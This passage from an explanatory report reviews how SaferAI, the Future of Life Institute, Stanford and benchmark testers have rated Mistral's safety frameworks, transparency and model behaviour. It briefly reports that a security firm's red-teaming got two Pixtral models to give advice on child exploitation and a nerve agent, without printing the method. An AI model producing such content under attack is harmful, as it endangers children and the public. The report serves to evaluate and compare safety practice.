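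| Incident reporting | Partial | A promise to report child abuse material, but nothing for other serious incidents | Not counted |

The missing security policy matters mainly before release, when someone could steal a model that Mistral has not finished testing. The lack of thresholds is more serious, because outsiders cannot tell what test result would have led Mistral to delay or cancel the release of Large 4.

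Some other signatories of the Code have explained publicly how they intend to comply. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

Anthropic has gone further with its Frontier Compliance Framework. The Future of Life Institute describes the March 2026 version, which treats an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage as an example of systemic risk. The framework sets two tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and sabotage or loss of control. A model falls in the lower cyberattack tier if it gives attackers meaningful help, and in the higher tier if it can carry out complete operations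 by itself. If a serious incident occurs, Anthropic notifies an incident commander, assembles a team of specialists, and reports to the authorities by the legal deadline.

Anthropic defines its tiers mostly in words rather than numbers, which leaves the company considerable room for judgement. But outsiders can still ask which tier a model has reached and compare the answer with its test results. Mistral has published cyber scores for Large 4 but no tiers to judge them against.

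Part of the difference may come from American law. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites, but the EU Code does not.

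## How have SaferAI and other raters judged Mistral?

Three organisations have graded Mistral's safety practices or its openness about them, and all three gave it low marks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated Mistral's risk management "very weak" in October 2024. In December 2025, Stanford researchers gave Mistral 18 out of 100 for transparency. The Future of Life Institute placed it last of nine companies in July 2026. Tests of how Mistral's models behave have produced mixed results, mostly for models it has since replaced.

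### SaferAI's first ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, four months before the Seoul deadline and nine months before the Code existed. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024), SaferAI assessed how companies red-teamed their models, identified the ways a model could cause harm, and planned to reduce the risks. SaferAI did not red-team any models itself.

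SaferAI scored Anthropic highest of the six companies, at 2.2 out of 5, and labelled it "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", while xAI came last with zero. Chow gives figures only for Anthropic and xAI, so Mistral's exact score is unclear, but it was between theirs.

In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI explains that "strong" risk management requires a score above 4 out of 5, and that every company was far from that level. Mistral's label put it near the bottom of a group whose leader scored barely half of what SaferAI wanted.

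The ratings also depended heavily on what companies published. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said xAI received zero because it had published barely anything about risk management. Mistral may have lost marks for the same reason, in which case its label reflects how little it published more than the quality of its internal work.

SaferAI designed its criteria to be compatible with the AI Act, but the rating cannot show whether Mistral complies with the Code. The rating also predates Large 3 and Large 4.

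### The framework study that leaves Mistral out

By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to rating companies' published frameworks. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), the new method has 65 criteria. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, and 100% if the company has implemented the measure in an exemplary way.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, set out the method in full. They group the criteria under four headings:

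- **Risk identification:** how the company finds both known and unknown dangers.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model has reached that level.
- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company discloses.

For each criterion, the researchers quote the framework, explain the score and suggest an improvement. In the March 2026 revision, total scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company could reach 51% by matching the best existing framework on each criterion. The gap between the median and this combined best score is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined best is 75%.

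The study does not include Mistral because it covers only the twelve companies with published frameworks, the same number that METR lists. Mistral had no framework to assess, so its absence is not equivalent to a score of zero, which would mean that SaferAI had read its framework and found nothing of value in it.

Because SaferAI rates public frameworks, a company that publishes nothing can avoid a low score. Cohere released a thin framework and now has the lowest score in the table, while Mistral has no score. xAI ranked below Mistral in 2024 but has since published a framework, so critics can now quote its score. SaferAI could remove this advantage by listing every company that promised a framework in Seoul and marking those that have not produced one. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, but the update also covers public frameworks, and Mistral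 had none to assess.

A good score would not prove that a company's models are safe either. Stelling and colleagues warn that they measured whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may not follow them. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

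### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies whether or not they have a framework. The institute first included Mistral in its AI Safety Index in July 2026, as eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* notes. A panel of seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas. The institute then averaged the results.

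Mistral scored 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The table compares its grades with those of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer ranked just above it, and Anthropic, which came first.

| Area | Mistral | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | F | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | F | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | B |
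| Information sharing | D- | D- | B+ |
| Overall | F (0.33) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

For the safety frameworks area, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own panel assigned the grades. Four of the nine companies had no framework: Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. They could still earn a little credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as "generic". Alibaba and Z.ai each got a D- because reviewers also credited them for having dedicated safety teams. Mistral got an F, which shows how a company without a framework can score when a rater applies SaferAI's approach to it instead of leaving it out.

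The existential safety grade concerns plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company did well, and Mistral was one of six that got an F. The institute criticises Mistral's leaders for consistently downplaying the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismissing them.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, still held that position in September 2026, when he told CNBC that the American debate about AI safety had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). His remarks support the institute's description of Mistral's public position, but they are weak evidence about its engineering, because a company can think its rivals exaggerate the danger and still test its own models carefully.

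On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Mistral, while others pointed out that there were no reports of it retaliating against whistleblowers. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is generally hard to distinguish from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

Coming last also means less than it might seem, because the index covers only nine companies and developers outside it could have done worse. The institute chose mainly companies with the most capable models, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The panel's evidence also predates Shieldstral and Large 4.

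The institute recommends that Mistral publish a full framework and explain its governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety, and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. Mistral could follow the first recommendation without changing its models.

### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures what companies disclose, not whether their models are safe. The Stanford-based team contacted 23 companies in April 2025. Seven prepared reports about themselves, and the team wrote six more. Companies could earn one point on each of 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, and IBM scored highest, with 95.

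Mistral earned 18 points for Medium 3, less than half the average. In its report on the model, Stanford CRFM gave no points for the first 41 indicators, which cover the training data, computing power, development process, basic design and access to the model.

Nine of the report's indicators most relevant to a safety framework concern risks and mitigations, and Mistral scored zero on all nine. It had not disclosed which risks it considered while developing Medium 3, how the model performed on tests for them, whether outsiders tested it before release, or how well any safeguards added during training worked. Mistral also received no point for risk thresholds. A company can earn that point by stating that it uses no thresholds, so the zero shows only that Mistral had said nothing about them.

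Mistral did better on information for customers. It earned points for explaining which uses it forbids, how it enforces those rules and what protections other developers can add to their products. It also earned a point for describing measures against the theft of model weights. Its terms of service call the weights "highly confidential" and mention watermarks that make a model traceable. These terms mainly govern customers with special access to a model, so they are not a full policy for protecting unreleased models.

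Stanford gave Mistral another point for signing the Seoul commitments and the Code but did not check whether the company had kept them.

Mistral earned three of the 18 points for being clear about protections it does not offer. Its terms forbid customers from testing its products for vulnerabilities. Stanford CRFM took this to mean that Mistral has no bug bounty (payment for finding flaws), no process for outsiders to report flaws responsibly, and no legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith. Mistral is open about this policy, but the policy could discourage people from finding problems.

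The choice of model probably lowered Mistral's total. Medium 3 was not open-weight, so it could not earn the point for releasing weights, and Mistral had not disclosed the model's size or architecture. Large 3 would probably have scored better on these indicators. It might not have done much better on risk, since the Future of Life Institute found no published tests of severe risks for it either.

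Mistral's total is also hard to compare with its 2024 result, because the team designed this edition's indicators in early 2025. A change in the total could reflect new questions, a different model or a real change in what Mistral disclosed.

### Tests of how the models behave

Frameworks and disclosure scores do not show how a model responds when someone asks it for help with a crime. The most alarming result is still from May 2025, when the security company Enkrypt AI got two models in Mistral's Pixtral family to give advice on child exploitation and a nerve agent.

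Enkrypt has a commercial interest in showing that AI models need more protection, which is a reason for other testers to repeat the work, but the dangerous answers are still real. Red-teamers look for the worst behaviour they can produce, so their results don't show how often ordinary users would see it.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reached a more favourable result with a different method. It gives a model a fixed set of prompts and grades the answers on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent". The hazards tested include child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons, the same two kinds of danger as in Enkrypt's examples. MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* rates the model "very good" overall.

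A second result, MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, is also "very good", this time in French. MLCommons tested the model together with a filter on its answers, so the rating is useful to a business that keeps the filter but doesn't show how the model behaves without one.

These results do not contradict Enkrypt's. The companies tested different models, and a model that handles ordinary written requests well may still fail when an attacker uses images or looks for weaknesses. An overall rating can also hide a poor result on one hazard.

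More recent evidence is less favourable to Mistral. For the current harms area of its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute used several outside benchmarks, including two from Stanford and a set from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Mistral and DeepSeek performed much worse on these than the other companies. Mistral's F in this area also reflects other evidence, such as how companies protect users' privacy and govern military work. The institute notes that Mistral builds defence applications but disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy them.

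None of these tests covers Large 4, which Mistral released later.

### Are the ratings fair to Mistral?

Mistral objects that the AI Safety Index penalises open models. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it argues that businesses using its models can decide how to adapt them and which safety controls they need. It also describes open models, which outsiders can examine, as a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe. Mistral also told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that the index does not suit its approach to developing models.

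The objection has some merit. One indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by training the model further, which is very hard once people have the weights. SaferAI's criteria also give credit for monitoring how people use a model, which a developer can't do when the model runs on someone else's computers.

But most of Mistral's low grades have little to do with open weights. An open-weight developer can publish a framework, test for dangerous capabilities before release, name the person responsible for the decision and adopt a whistleblowing policy. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. They still finished in the bottom five, which could mean that the index is biased against open models or that these companies do less safety work.

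Outsiders can examine the weights to learn what a model does, but that alone cannot show them what Mistral would have refused to release.

Another objection concerns the raters' own views. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several members of its panel share those concerns. Some of this affects the indicators directly, since companies can gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both indicators fall under information sharing, where Mistral received its best grade, so they do not explain its F grades in the other five areas.

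SaferAI has a similar problem, because it helped write the standard it uses to judge companies. Stelling and colleagues based their 65 criteria on an earlier risk management framework by Campos and others, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some of the criteria, such as internal audits and a dedicated executive risk officer, would be easier for a large company to meet. But they are demanding even for the biggest developers. Only Anthropic documents a role similar to a risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

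SaferAI and the institute also share indicators and evidence, so their agreement about Mistral should not count as two independent findings. Stanford's result is better corroboration, because its team used a different method and was assessing transparency rather than risk management. Stanford and the institute both looked for published tests of severe risks and for thresholds that would stop a release, and found neither at Mistral. They could not see any tests or documents that Mistral keeps private.
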